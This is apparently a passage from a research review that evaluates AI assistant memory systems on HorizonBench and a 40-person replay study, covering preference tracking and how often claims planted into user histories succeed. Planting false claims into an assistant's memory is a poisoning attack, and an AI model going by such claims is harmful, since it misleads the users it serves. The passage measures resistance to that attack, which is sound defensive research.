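For *Why Bother Me Again?*, two annotators read 112 simulated sessions and found that the user's reactions revealed the intended preference in 99.3% of them. This makes the scoring fair, because an attentive assistant could have found the preference. But the test may be too easy, since few real people reveal their preferences so reliably.

Li and colleagues had three annotators rate almost every question in HorizonBench, and the annotators judged the flow of the conversation realistic in 99.7% of the individual ratings. Earlier, human readers had found that some replies in a draft of the benchmark leaked the simulator's internal numbers, as in "your spontaneity tolerance is at 0.6".

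Readers can catch strange sentences like that one, but they can't tell from a plausible conversation whether real users change their minds as often as simulated ones, or for the same reasons. They also can't tell how often real users paste in text without reading it, which largely determines how much a laundered claim matters.

### A puzzling score on HorizonBench

Hossain and colleagues also ran CAPTURE on HorizonBench without further training. They did not help build that benchmark, so it is an independent test of whether CAPTURE follows preference changes, though not of whether it resists attacks. They report a "belief revision accuracy" of 0.78. This seems surprisingly high, because the best of the 25 models that Li and colleagues tested answered only 52.8% of the questions correctly, and CAPTURE relies on much smaller models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 15.9% on part of the benchmark,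 with long histories cut to fit.

The two figures almost certainly measure different things. Li and colleagues have no measure called belief revision accuracy, and Hossain and colleagues never define theirs. BeliefShift has a measure with that name, but it requires a numerical score for the user's stance, which HorizonBench doesn't provide.

The other scores also suggest a measure other than ordinary accuracy. A small model without personalization gets 0.42, although HorizonBench keeps only questions that five models answered wrongly without the full history. If 0.42 were ordinary accuracy, that model would have beaten all but three of the 25 larger ones. In the CAPTURE results, retrieving the newest material also scores higher than reading the full history (0.79 against 0.72). But when Li and colleagues tried it with five other models, it lowered accuracy on changed preferences.

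The 0.78 therefore doesn't show that CAPTURE outperforms the leading models on HorizonBench. The scores may still be useful for comparing the methods Hossain and colleagues ran themselves, provided they used the same measure for all of them. CAPTURE is level with newest-first retrieval and the Transformer (0.77) on belief revision. It leads on "contradiction resolution", another measure they don't define, with 0.72 against 0.68 for the Transformer and 0.58 for newest-first retrieval. Hossain and colleagues say CAPTURE only narrowly passes the test of external data.

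### Replaying the histories of 40 people

To test the systems on real histories, Hossain and colleagues had 40 people use an assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks. The assistant had no lasting memory and was the same for everyone, so none of the systems being compared could influence what people wrote. At the end of each session, participants labelled each preference the extractor had found as genuine, temporary, specific to one context or incorrect.

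The researchers then replayed these histories to each memory system and planted six claims per person, 240 in total. No participant saw any of the claims.

| Method | Planted claims that succeeded (95% interval) | Answers preferred (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 12% (7 to 18) | 67.5% (62.0 to 73.0) |
| Source filter | 15% (9 to 22) | 58.5% (53.0 to 64.0) |
| Transformer | 17% (11 to 24) | 65.8% (60.2 to 71.0) |
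| StateMem | 28% (20 to 36) | 63.0% (57.5 to 68.5) |
| Newest-first retrieval | 43% (35 to 51) | 60.5% (55.0 to 66.0) |

In the study with participants, CAPTURE's lead over StateMem in preferred answers is 4.5 points (interval 1.0 to 8.0), down from 5.4 in the simulation. Participants also rated pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them, and gave CAPTURE an average of 4.1 out of 5 and StateMem 3.8. The systems' ranking on resistance to poisoning is similar to the one in the simulation, but CAPTURE's advantage is less clear here than in preferred answers. Its interval overlaps heavily with the source filter's, and its lead over the Transformer could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

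The replay properly tests only one of the two errors. The researchers report how often planted claims succeeded, but not how many genuine changes each system followed. Participants labelled only what the extractor had found, so such a count would have left out any change the extractor missed. Two or three weeks may also be too short for many lasting changes.

The replay also overstates how well asking would work in practice. CAPTURE asked a question on 7.1% of turns, and the replay used participants' stored labels as answers that were always correct, whereas 8% of answers in the simulation were wrong. A real person might misread the question or approve a claim out of habit. Participants also gave their labels at the end of a session, when they had been asked to think about their preferences, rather than in the middle of other work.

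Because the histories were already fixed, a question could not annoy anyone or change what they wrote next, which may make asking questions look better than it would in real use. Participants also could not correct a wrong answer, which may make the assistant look worse, since a real user who kept getting short answers might have complained, giving the assistant more evidence.
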